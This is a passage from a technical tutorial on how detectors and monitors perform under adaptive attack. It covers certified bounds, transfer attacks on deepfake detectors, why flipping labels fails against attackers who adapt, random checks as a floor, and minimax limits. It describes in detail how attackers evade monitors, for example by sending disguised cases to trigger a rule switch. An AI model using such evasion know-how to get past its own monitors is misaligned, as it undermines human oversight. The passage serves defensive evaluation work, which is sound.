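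The lowest score an attacker can reach is 1.7, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. The method gives a lower figure because it treats a and b as if they could vary independently. The lowest value of a requires x₁ = 0.5 and the highest value of b requires x₁ = 0.7, so no input has both.

Suppose the testers' search stops at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.45, where the score is 1.85. At a threshold of 1.8, they would count this case as caught, although a better attack evades the monitor. At a threshold of 1.6, the monitor catches every permitted version, but the testers cannot prove this with interval bound propagation. At 1.5 or below, the proof succeeds. Computing the lower limit for every harmful case and using these limits as scores gives the guaranteed curve.

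The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but the slack tends to grow from layer to layer, so the limits for an ordinary deep network are often useless. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network with a penalty on wide ranges can keep them narrow. Exact methods avoid the slack but can take far too long. When Gowal and colleagues used one to check their results, they gave it ten minutes per picture, tried a looser method if it ran out of time, and counted the picture as vulnerable if that failed too, so their count of vulnerable pictures could be too high but not too low.

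### What GOOD and ProoD achieved

In 2020 Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a family of detectors called GOOD to keep their certified limits low on unfamiliar images. They applied this training to all the unfamiliar training images for GOOD-100, and to only the easiest 80% for GOOD-80. Meinke and colleagues later built ProoD, which has a different design. The table gives AUCs from both papers.

| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
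|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| GOOD-100 | Digits | Letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| GOOD-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| ProoD | Animals | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

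The attack could change each color value by up to 0.3 of its full range for the digits, 0.03 for the house numbers and 0.01 for the rest, so rows with different limits are not directly comparable.

With house numbers as the familiar images, GOOD-100 has a worst-case AUC between 0.981 and 0.984, which is high and almost exactly known. For digits and letters, the worst-case AUC is between 0.033 and 0.538. The detector may fail almost completely under the best attack, or the certificate may be very loose, and we cannot tell which from these bounds. Both papers report a guaranteed AUC of 0 for detectors without a usable certificate, which means only that no lower bound above 0 has been proved. ACET, for example, had a guaranteed AUC of 0 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but the attacks lowered its AUC only to 0.745.

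A detector can perform poorly even when the bracket is narrow. ProoD's worst-case AUC on CIFAR-100 is known almost exactly, and it is about 0.2, far worse than guessing.

Guarantees also lowered performance without an attack. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, GOOD-100's AUC was only 0.700, compared with 0.856 for GOOD-80. Bitterwolf and colleagues suspect this is because some of the supposedly unfamiliar training images showed the same kinds of object as the familiar ones, so GOOD-100 could keep its confidence low on them only by also lowering it on familiar images.

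ProoD avoids much of this cost by combining two networks. An ordinary classifier names the object, and a small certified network estimates the probability p that the picture is familiar. With K classes, the combined confidence can never exceed

1/K + p × (K − 1)/K.

If K = 10 and interval bound propagation shows that no permitted change can raise p above 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 0.28. The bound holds even if the attacker fools the ordinary classifier completely, so only the small network needs a certificate.

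### Later certificates

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) put a network that removes noise from images in front of ProoD's main classifier and called the result DISTRO. They also reported results at a fixed FPR. The table shows their CIFAR-10 averages, converted to the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

| Detector | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial TPR | Guaranteed TPR |
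|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 0.781 | 0.575 | 52% | 28% |
| ProoD | 0.642 | 0.596 | 14% | 0% |
| DISTRO | 0.832 | 0.595 | 65% | 0% |

ProoD has the highest guaranteed AUC of the three, but at an FPR of 5% its certificate does not guarantee that it would catch any attacked images. An operator who needs a guarantee at a low FPR should therefore ask for one at that FPR rather than rely on the guaranteed AUC.

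DISTRO raised the adversarial AUC by 19 percentage points and left the guaranteed AUC almost unchanged, so the gap between them became much wider. The new component may have made the detector more robust, or just harder to attack with standard tools. Franco and colleagues note that the noise in this kind of defense makes standard attacks much less effective, so a stronger attack might close part of the gap.

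The bracket also provides a consistency check, since the guaranteed AUC can never exceed the adversarial AUC for the same attack set. In another comparison by Franco and colleagues, ATOM has a guaranteed AUC of 0.976 and an adversarial AUC of 0.628 at the same limit on changes. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an attack that lowers the AUC to 0.628 disproves a guarantee of 0.976.

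Another method of certification, randomized smoothing, works with any model. The monitor adds random noise to an input many times and uses the average score, which cannot change abruptly when the input changes a little. If individual scores lie between 0 and 1, the noise has standard deviation σ and the average score is g, then no change of total size r can lower the average below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − r/σ).

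With an average of 0.9 and a change of size σ, the lower bound is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that smoothing bounds depend only on the average, the noise level and the size of the change, not on how the model works. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses such bounds to certify anomaly detectors for time series.

These certificates apply only to the smoothed monitor, so the operator has to run that version. They hold only with high probability, because the average is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each image and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%.

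*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy was lower in every comparison, as it should be, and the gap reached 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious certificate based on only 200 noisy copies. But the attacks were made using a different model, without access to the detector, so weak attacks could also explain part of the gap.

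### When attackers lack access

A curve measured with full access may be far too pessimistic for the many real attackers who cannot see the monitor's weights or scores. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much difference access makes. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images to evade each detector in turn, changing no color value by more than 8/255 of its range, and tested the altered images on all the others.

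They used two attacks. One was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, adapted to these detectors. The other searched for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table gives mean attack success rates among images that the target detector caught before the attack. The last column applies these rates to a detector with a TPR of 80% before the attack, assuming that images it had already missed stay missed.

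| How the attacker made the altered images | Success | TPR left |
|---|---|---|
| On the target itself, AutoAttack | 99.78% | 0.2% |
| On one other detector, AutoAttack | 7.21% | 74% |
| On one other detector, second attack | 19.52% | 64% |
| On dissimilar detectors, best result per image | 64.48% | 28% |
| On any other detectors, best result per image | 96.37% | 3% |

With full access, the attack reduces the TPR to almost zero. The resulting lower bound is valid, but it is too close to zero for an operator to learn much from it about attackers without access. The same monitor would still catch most images from an attacker who picks one other detector at random and sends each image once.

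The 7% applies only to some attackers without access. The last two rows count an attack on an image as successful if any altered version, from either attack, evades the target. For the dissimilar detectors, Mamede and colleagues excluded any with the target's network design or its full set of manipulated training images, and the attacks still succeeded on almost two-thirds of the images. They describe these two rows as upper limits for an attacker without feedback, who would not know which version to send. But an attacker who can retry freely could send the versions one by one until one gets through.

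Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker's practice detector resembles the target. With AutoAttack, sharing the target's network design raised success by 22 percentage points. With the second attack, shared pretraining raised it by 21 points and shared training data by 19. An operator who builds on a public pretrained network therefore makes it easier for attackers to practice on a similar detector, even if the final weights stay secret.

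Operators who rely on limited access should have testers measure a separate curve for it, using a large pool of substitute detectors and the real system's retry limit. The 60 detectors differ from a mature product in that their mean AUC without an attack was only 0.753 on the full mix of manipulations, and each configuration was trained only once.

### Adding more signals

Operators sometimes argue that the deployed system will beat the measured curve because it also uses signals the tested monitor lacked, such as account history or a second detector. This claim is about two different monitors, whereas the lower bound is about the same monitor under two sets of attackers.

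Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as a series of layers, all of which an attacker has to get past. If any layer in such a system can flag a case, adding layers cannot lower the TPR at fixed thresholds, so a valid lower bound on one layer's TPR also holds for the whole system. But each layer can add false alarms, so the system has to be compared at its own FPR.

The TPR can fall when the monitor uses a new signal to cancel flags. PhishIntention and DynaPhish share much of Phishpedia's design but add verification steps. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the added steps cut the FPR from 16% to 0%, but the TPR fell from 57% to 49% for PhishIntention and to 22% for DynaPhish. One of DynaPhish's filters affected 44% of the phishing pages.

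Adding a signal to a detector can also improve it without an attack but weaken it under one. Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD's small certified network alone, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. Its AUC was 0.726 without an attack and at least 0.656 under any permitted attack. Adding the ordinary classifier raised the AUC without an attack to 0.983, but attacks lowered the combined detector's AUC to 0.541. The combined detector's worst-case AUC is therefore provably lower than the small network's, probably because an attacker can easily manipulate the classifier's confidence.

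## Curves below the diagonal and why flipping the labels fails

Adaptive attacks often push a ROC curve below the diagonal. In the running example, the AUC falls to 0.240 when attackers can lower every harmful score by 3, and several of the image detectors that Meinke and colleagues attacked ended up with an AUC close to 0. The operator can correct such a monitor by flagging the cases it passes and passing the cases it flags, provided the harmful cases stay the same. Attackers who learn of the swap can usually beat it by no longer lowering their scores.

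### Why inversion works on fixed data

The usual advice for a classifier below the diagonal is to reverse all its decisions, which moves it above the diagonal. Fawcett (2006) gives this advice in *An introduction to ROC analysis*, a standard reference, reasoning that such a classifier has useful information but applies it the wrong way round. Howard and colleagues repeat the point in their 2026 tutorial, saying that an AUC below 0.5 means the two classes' scores are in the wrong order and calling a classifier with an AUC of 0 "a perfect (inverse) classifier".

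Flach and Wu, in *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*, apply the idea to part of a curve. Where the curve falls below the straight line between two better points, they treat the scores in that section as unreliable and consider inverting only those scores.

The proof is short. Suppose a monitor flags scores of t or more. The inverted rule flags scores below t, so it catches exactly the harmful cases that the original missed, and it raises false alarms on exactly the harmless cases that the original passed:

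inverted TPR = 1 − TPR and inverted FPR = 1 − FPR.

Flipping the labels moves a point on the ROC curve from (FPR, TPR) to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). If the original point is below the diagonal, TPR is less than FPR, so 1 − TPR is greater than 1 − FPR and the new point is above the diagonal. The AUC changes from A to 1 − A, because the flipped classifier ranks a harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one exactly when the original ranked it as less suspicious.

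On fixed data, flipping the labels turns an AUC below 0.5 into one above 0.5. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes ways to estimate the highest AUC that any classifier could reach on a given distribution. That value always lies between 0.5 and 1, so the paper recommends raising any estimate below 0.5 to 0.5. The AUC of a particular classifier under attack, however, can fall below 0.5. Testers should report it unchanged and switch off any software option that automatically picks the direction with the higher AUC.

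### The step that fails under attack

The textbook argument for flipping the labels uses the same scores for harmful cases under both rules, but attackers choose their scores to suit the rule they face. Under the best attack, the original rule's TPR at t is the share of harmful cases whose lowest permitted score is at least t. The remaining share, 1 − TPR, consists of cases that attackers can push below t. Flipping the labels would catch all these cases if attackers kept pushing them below t, but they have no reason to do so once the operator starts flagging everything there.

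An attacker who faces the inverted rule wants a score of t or more. The inverted rule is certain to catch a case only if every permitted version scores below t. Therefore

worst-case TPR of the inverted rule = 1 − the highest TPR that any attack gives the original rule.

The textbook calculation uses 1 minus the lowest TPR instead. In the earlier example with five harmful cases and a threshold of 1.645, the original rule's TPR under attack was 20%, so this calculation gives the inverted rule a TPR of 80%. But all five unaltered cases scored at least 2.1, so an attacker who sends them unaltered gets all five past the inverted rule.

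The attack set always includes leaving a case alone, so the highest TPR is at least the TPR without an attack. This gives a simple limit:

worst-case AUC of the inverted rule ≤ 1 − AUC without an attack.

Operators usually know a monitor's AUC without an attack before the adaptive test begins. If it is above 0.5, as it is for any monitor worth deploying, the inverted rule's worst-case AUC is below 0.5. This is true even for a weak monitor, such as the ATOM detector that Meinke and colleagues attacked, which lowered its AUC from 0.643 to 0.002. The inverted detector appears to have an AUC of 0.998, but attackers can reduce that to 0.357 by sending unaltered images.

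The original and inverted rules can both fail because an attacker can often move the same harmful case's score either up or down. For a random harmful case and a random harmless one, the original rule ranks the pair correctly under the best attack only if the lowest score the attacker can give the harmful case is above the harmless case's score. The inverted rule does so only if the highest score the attacker can give the harmful case is below the harmless case's score. These conditions can't both hold, so the two worst-case AUCs add up to at most 1. Ties aside, their sum falls short of 1 by the probability that the harmless case's score lies between those lowest and highest scores.

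### Inverting the running example

With a budget of 3, the mean harmful score is −1, below the harmless mean of 0. If the operator swaps flag and no-flag but keeps the old threshold of 1.645, the classifier will flag every score below it, including those of 95% of harmless cases. To return to an FPR of 5%, the operator also has to move the threshold to −1.645 and flag scores at or below it.

| Rule | What attackers do | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
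|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lower scores by 3 | 0.240 | 0.4% |
| Inverted | Still lower scores by 3 | 0.760 | 26% |
| Inverted | Leave cases unaltered | 0.079 | 0.01% |
| Inverted | Raise scores by 3 | 0.0002 | Almost 0 |

If attackers carry on as before, inversion appears to work. The AUC of 0.760 matches the original monitor's against a budget of 1, so the operator seems to have undone two-thirds of the attack. But if attackers stop disguising their cases, the inverted rule catches about one case in 7,500. The last row assumes that attackers can also raise scores by up to 3, though they hardly need to.

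Attackers need some skill to beat the original rule, because they have to find changes that lower the score without spoiling the case. The inverted rule lets ordinary harmful cases through, so people can beat it without any skill, even if they have never heard of the monitor.

### A deepfake detector with an AUC of 0.0005

The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked shows why flipping the labels can look tempting. It was trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single image generator, and it also recognized images from ten other generators. When Carlini and Farid made the smallest possible change to every pixel of the fake images, the AUC fell from about 0.966 to 0.0005.

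They also tried two attacks besides the single patch described earlier. The first changed an input to the generator so that everything it produced looked real to the detector. The second needed no access to the detector. They trained a weaker detector of their own, altered images to evade it, and sent the same images to the target detector. The table adds the AUC that the inverted rule would have, first on the attacked images and then on unaltered fakes.

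| Attack | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Inverted, same attack | Inverted, unaltered fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to every pixel | 0.966 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.034 |
| One patch for all fakes | 0.966 | 0.085 | 0.915 | 0.034 |
| Changed generator input | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| No access to the detector | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the inverted rule appears to separate attacked fakes from real photographs better than the original rule separated unmodified fakes from them. The attack had pushed the fakes' scores below those of nearly all real photographs, further than needed to pass as real, and the inverted rule would be detecting that excess. A forger who faces the inverted rule can upload the generator's output unmodified, which lowers the AUC to about 0.034. The first row also implies that for at least 96% of pairs of a fake and a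 real photograph, the forger can make the fake score either higher or lower than the photograph.

Carlini and Farid open with a 17-year-old student who, as a prank, invented a candidate for the US Congress and got Twitter to verify the account. The profile picture came from a website that generates faces. The detector rated it 87% likely to be fake, but after an imperceptible change rated it 99% likely to be real. An inverted rule would flag the altered picture and pass the one the student actually used. Carlini and Farid argue that a detector is valuable even if a committed attacker can defeat it, because it makes deception harder for people like this student. Inverting the detector would remove that benefit.

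### Three detectors that measure reconstruction error

Carlini and Farid attacked a trained classifier. Some newer detectors instead use the autoencoder found in many image generators, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. An autoencoder tends to rebuild its own generator's pictures more accurately than photographs, so a detector can flag pictures with a low reconstruction error. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. AEROBLADE uses the error itself. HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy, to concentrate on fine detail, and RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy.

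Demchenko and colleagues altered fake pictures to make them harder to rebuild. One attack moved a picture's code as far as possible from the original code, while the other directly increased the difference between the picture and its rebuilt copy. They altered 300 fakes from three generators and left 100 real photographs unchanged. The AUC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or less once the attack could change each color value by 3/255 or 4/255 of its range.

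An operator who inverted these detectors would flag pictures with a high reconstruction error. That would catch fakes altered in this way, but attackers could then get past the detectors by submitting unaltered fakes, which have a low error.

Some of these AUCs may be below 0.5 only by chance. With 100 fakes and 100 photographs, an AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a detector that is no better than chance could easily score 0.45. Flipping the labels of such a detector would not improve it, even on fixed data.

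The full version of RDD also has a second component, which improved under attack. It measures how well the generator's noise-removing network handles the picture's code. On 100 fakes from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, this component was close to guessing when the attack's changes were small. It became more reliable as they grew, because larger changes moved the pictures away from anything the network had learned to handle, which made the attack itself detectable. The component helped much less against the attack on the rebuilt copy. Both attacks targeted the autoencoder and ignored this component, so the improvement was measured only against attacks that weren't adapted to it. Someone attacking the full detector would include the component in the search, or make smaller changes.

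### Flagging both very high and very low scores

An operator could keep flagging high scores and also flag suspiciously low ones, instead of inverting the monitor. In the running example, cut-offs at 1.96 and −1.96 keep the FPR at 5%, because 2.5% of harmless cases score above the upper cut-off and 2.5% score below the lower one.

| Harmful cases | TPR, flag 1.645 or more | TPR, flag beyond ±1.96 |
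|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64% | 52% |
| All lowered by 3 | 0.4% | 17% |
| All lowered by 2 | 5% | 5% |
| Best attack on each rule | 0.4% | 0.15% |

The two-sided rule catches 17% of the old attack, nearly all at the low end. Attackers respond by lowering each case's score just enough to land between the cut-offs. If they can move a score by up to 3 in either direction, they fail only with cases that start at 4.96 or higher, about 0.15% of the total. Attackers who can only lower scores do almost as well.

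The two-sided rule therefore has a lower worst-case TPR than the one-sided rule. To offset the false alarms from the lower cut-off, the operator had to raise the upper cut-off from 1.645 to 1.96, which lets more harmful cases through. The lower cut-off catches almost no attackers who know about it. The two-sided rule does somewhat better against attackers who cannot see individual scores. If they lower every harmful score by 2, the harmful scores match the harmless ones and the rule catches 5% of harmful cases.

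### Random flagging as a floor

An operator who can accept an FPR of 5% could ignore the monitor's scores and flag 5% of cases at random. Random flagging catches 5% of harmful cases however well attackers disguise them, because the choice doesn't depend on what a case contains. Its ROC curve is the diagonal, and its AUC is 0.5 under every attack in the attack set.

If a monitor's curve under attack lies below the diagonal, the monitor guarantees a lower detection rate than random checks with the same number of false alarms. In the running example with a budget of 3 and an FPR of 5%, the monitor catches about 4 of every 1,000 harmful cases, while random checks would catch about 50. *Carnival Booth* makes a similar argument about a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed in 1999 to select airline passengers for closer scrutiny. The paper argues that relying on profiles made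 the system less secure than random searches.

A measured curve clearly below the diagonal is enough to reach this conclusion, even if testers didn't use the strongest possible attack, because the worst-case curve cannot be higher than the measured one. This assumes that the altered cases still do harm.

Random checks provide this floor only if attackers can't predict them, so checking every twentieth person in a queue doesn't work if people can choose their places. Retries must also be limited, because each attempt has a 95% chance of escaping a 5% check.

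A monitor whose curve falls below the diagonal may still be worth keeping, since many harmful cases may arrive unaltered. In the running example, the monitor catches 64% of unaltered cases and 0.4% of those that use the best attack. It catches more than random checks do as long as at least 8% of harmful cases are unaltered. An operator may reasonably keep it, or use some random checks alongside it, but should not claim that it guarantees anything against attackers who adapt.

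### When reversing decisions can work

Flipping the labels fails because the attacker chooses the harmful cases after the defender sets the rule. If those cases are already fixed when the defender changes the rule, the textbook proof that flipping works applies.

**A campaign that doesn't adapt.** Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, studied attackers who send disguised cases in large numbers. During such a campaign, harmful cases can become common at scores that used to indicate a harmless case. Echauz and colleagues, who worked at the security company Symantec, proposed a repair:

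1. Collect recent scores, together with estimates of which cases were really harmful.
2. Estimate how likely a case with each score now is to be harmful.
3. Use that probability as the new score.

The repaired monitor reverses the original decisions only in the ranges of scores where harmful cases have overtaken harmless ones.

They tested this on images of digits and on a malware scanner. For the scanner, they took 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files and added bytes to the ends of files until the scanner confidently misclassified them. This produced 524 malicious files classified as clean and 512 clean files classified as malicious. Adding these files to the test lowered the ROC curve to around the diagonal. The repair raised the curve again, but the scanner still did worse than before the attack.

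The possible gain from flagging low scores depends on what share of harmful cases use the old attack. In the running example, if all of them do, inverting the rule raises the TPR at an FPR of 5% from 0.4% to 26%. If only half do and the rest are unaltered, the best rule at the same FPR flags scores above about 1.82 or below about −2.16. This raises the overall TPR only from 32% to 35%, because the rule misses more of the unaltered cases, which largely offsets its gain on the attacked ones.

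Reversal also does harm without a campaign. In a theoretical model with well-understood scores, Echauz and colleagues found that reversing decisions in the uncertain range under normal conditions reduced accuracy from 93% to 79%. With the digits, it raised the FPR almost tenfold. The operator therefore has to notice when a campaign starts and ends, which requires labels. These may arrive in less than a second if the device can query an online service, or after days if it is rarely connected.

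An operator without labels could watch for an unusual number of scores near the threshold, but this would have missed the malware campaign because the disguised files scored far from the threshold. In some other campaigns, the curve falls but no range of scores is worth reversing. Echauz and colleagues say their method is "not a panacea". Their experiments show that it can repair the damage from one set of altered cases, but they don't show what happens when attackers respond to the repair.

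An attacker can't alter a case that the defender has stored securely. Carlini and Farid give the example of a fact-checking organization that scans old news photographs with a new detector. By then, the organization probably knows how the forgers worked. Carlini and Farid expect forgers to have the advantage over hours or days and defenders to have it over months or years. But a false image on social media may do most of its harm within hours, so finding it later helps with attribution and deterrence more than prevention.

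Deterrence may be enough for some purposes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching secure hardware to AI chips so that developers can prove what they used the chips for. One option is a classifier that checks usage logs for forbidden work. A developer who doesn't mind being caught trying could keep changing a forbidden workload until the classifier passed it. To deter developers who want to stay hidden, Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier from time to time and running it on old logs, so that a hidden violation would have to fool every later version. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifiers caught every disguise they had trained on, which suggests that rescanning could expose old disguises once the defender knows about them.

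Attackers can prepare for later scans by lowering the scores of harmful cases only enough to match those of harmless ones. In the running example, lowering every harmful case's score by 3 makes those scores unusually low, so an inverted rule can find the cases later. Lowering them by 2 gives harmful and harmless cases the same score distribution, so no later rule that uses only this score can do better than chance. The drawback for the attacker is that the original monitor catches 5% of the harmful cases instead of 0.4%. A defender who plans to rescan should therefore store the full cases, not just the scores, so that a later monitor can look for other signs.

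Reversal can also work for a while if attackers get no feedback. If they can see which cases the monitor flags, they are likely to notice the change quickly. In the running example, an attacker who sends ten cases lowered by 3 has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one flagged under the original rule and a 95% chance under the inverted rule. Operators can slow this learning by delaying the consequences of a flag, but harmful cases may succeed in the meantime. They also have to keep the change secret from everyone who might pass it on, including honest users whose cases the monitor has started to flag.

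### Testing an inverted rule

An inverted rule is a new decision rule, so testers have to run the adaptive attack again, this time against that rule:

1. Draw the original rule's ROC curve without an attack. If this curve is also below the diagonal, someone may have swapped the labels or the direction of the score. This can easily happen with reconstruction error, where a low value means that a picture is probably fake. Correct the mistake and test the corrected monitor from the beginning.
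2. If the original curve is above the diagonal without an attack, score the unaltered harmful cases with the inverted rule. Its AUC will be 1 minus the original AUC. Since this is below 0.5, the test can stop here if attackers are able to adapt.
3. In any other case, freeze the inverted rule with its new threshold and search for the versions of each harmful case that now look least suspicious. The search should maximize the original score instead of minimizing it. Keep the highest score among the versions that still do harm, and draw the curve from those scores.
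4. For a two-sided rule, or one that reverses only some ranges of scores, search for versions that land in any range the rule does not flag.

If the operator plans to switch rules automatically, testers should attack the whole procedure, including the trigger for switching and the delay before labels arrive. Otherwise they may miss an attack that exploits the switch. For example, an attacker could send a burst of low-value, heavily disguised cases until the monitor inverts its rule, then send the valuable ones undisguised. In the running example, the original rule would have caught 64% of the valuable cases, and the inverted rule would catch almost none.

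## Whether any other rule could do better

A monitor can do badly under attack because its decision rule is poor, or because attackers can make harmful cases look just like harmless ones. A better rule helps only with the first problem. To tell which problem a monitor has, testers can compare its worst-case TPR with the highest TPR that any rule could guarantee at the same FPR.

### The operator's rule and the attacker's reply

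This comparison comes from a game between the operator and the attacker. The operator picks a rule, which may be randomized, so that it gives each score a probability of a flag anywhere from 0 to 1. The rule must keep the FPR at or below a fixed level, such as 5%. The attacker then changes the harmful cases, within the attack set, to make the TPR as low as possible. The operator looks for the rule that leaves the highest TPR after this reply:

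best guaranteed TPR = max over rules of (min over attacks of the TPR).

Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, analyze a similar game in which the two sides choose at the same time. Their defender judges long sequences of symbols only by how often each symbol occurs. They found a single attack that is close to the best reply to every rule such a defender could use, so an attacker who has it gains little from learning the rule.

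### The best rule against a known attack

The maximum covers infinitely many rules, so it helps to start with an attack the operator already knows. The harmful scores then have a known distribution, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule. That rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is among harmful cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, by Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, states that a rule flagging every score whose ratio is above some cut-off has the highest TPR possible at its FPR. To reach the permitted FPR, the rule may also have to flag a random selection of the scores exactly at the cut-off.

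The operator can allow only a limited number of false alarms. The best rule therefore starts by flagging the scores with the highest ratio of harmful to benign density, since these catch the most harmful cases per false alarm. If attackers in the running example lower every harmful score by 1, the ratio at a score s is e^(s − 1/2). This rises with s, so the best rule is an ordinary threshold.

### The least favorable distribution

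The attacker can always use any given attack, so no rule can guarantee the operator more than the best rule achieves against that attack. The distribution of harmful scores that makes this limit lowest is called the least favorable distribution.

With a budget of 1, two steps solve the running example:

1. Suppose attackers lower every harmful score by 1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with an FPR of 5% catches more than 26% of these cases.
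2. The threshold of 1.645 catches at least 26% under every permitted attack, because lowering each score by the full budget is the most damaging reply to a threshold.

The best guaranteed TPR is therefore exactly 26%. The same argument works at every FPR, so no other rule based on this score can guarantee an AUC above 0.760. An operator who needs more than 26% has to find a better score or restrict the attacker.

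With a budget of 2, attackers can make the two score distributions identical, so no rule can guarantee a TPR above its FPR. Flagging at random already achieves a TPR equal to its FPR. The same is true with a budget of 3, since attackers can choose to use only 2 of it.

| Budget | Threshold rule, AUC | Best guaranteed AUC | Threshold rule, TPR at 5% FPR | Best guaranteed TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
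| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.4% | 5% |

In the last row, random flagging beats the threshold, and no rule based on this score can guarantee more than random flagging does.

*Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) shows that this method works for a wide class of problems, including ones where the harmless distribution is uncertain too. Under the paper's conditions, the same pair of distributions is least favorable at every FPR, and the rule with the best worst-case guarantee is the Neyman–Pearson rule for that pair. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) notes that if the two sets of possible distributions overlap, no rule can tell the classes apart in the worst case, as happens in the running example at budgets of 2 or more.

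Such a pair does not always exist. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of distributions limited by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Testers who find no such pair can still set limits on the best worst-case performance any rule can achieve. They can use any attack to set an upper limit, and any rule whose worst case they can calculate to set a lower limit.

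*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014) defines the security margin as the largest distortion budget at which a defender with enough data can still reliably tell two sources apart. This margin equals the earth mover's distance between the sources, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the running example, it is 2.

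### When the cases themselves are indistinguishable

When one monitor's score cannot separate the classes under attack, a better monitor may still do so, because two cases with the same score can differ in ways it would detect. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) therefore analyzes the cases themselves rather than their scores. If an attacker can make two cases from different classes identical, no classifier can label both correctly.

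The idea gives testers a simple calculation. Take equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and pair off as many as possible so that the attacker could turn each paired harmful case into an exact copy of its partner. Any rule treats the copy and the partner alike, so on these cases

TPR under the best attack ≤ FPR + share of harmful cases without a partner.

If 900 of 1,000 harmful cases have partners, no rule with an FPR of 5% can guarantee a TPR above 15%.

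Bhagoji and colleagues let the attacker alter both classes, so they paired two pictures if the attacker could move both to the same point. They used 2,000 pictures from each of two classes in three standard datasets. Networks trained to resist attacks made more errors than the calculated minimum, and the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew, which suggests that better classifiers may exist. But the calculated minimum tends to be too low, because a finite sample contains fewer close pairs than the full population. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of bound to problems with more than two classes.

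For many monitors, no harmful case can be identical to a harmless one. A malicious program changed into an exact copy of a harmless program no longer does any harm, so a perfect rule exists in principle, even if nobody can build it. Identical cases are possible when harm depends on something outside the case. For example, a thief and a cardholder can make identical payments, and a person and a language model can write the same sentence.

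An attacker may not need to know the rule. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, considers an attacker who sees a list of n independent standard normal numbers, treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and must move that point by exactly a distance R. The attacker can nearly always move it in a random direction that keeps it equally far from the origin, so that the new list has the same distribution as an untouched one. With ten numbers and R = 2, Smirnov's bound implies that no test can have a TPR more than about 0.02 percentage points above its FPR. Attackers who choose their changes before seeing the data are much easier to detect.

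### A ceiling from total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the running example with a budget of 1, the event with the largest difference is a score of 0.5 or more. That range includes 69.1% of attacked harmful cases and 30.9% of harmless ones, so TV is 0.383.

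A flag is an event, so no rule's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than TV. It can't exceed 1 either, so the ROC curve has to stay below the line TPR = FPR + TV until that line reaches the top of the plot. The corner above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives the ceiling that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved:

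AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

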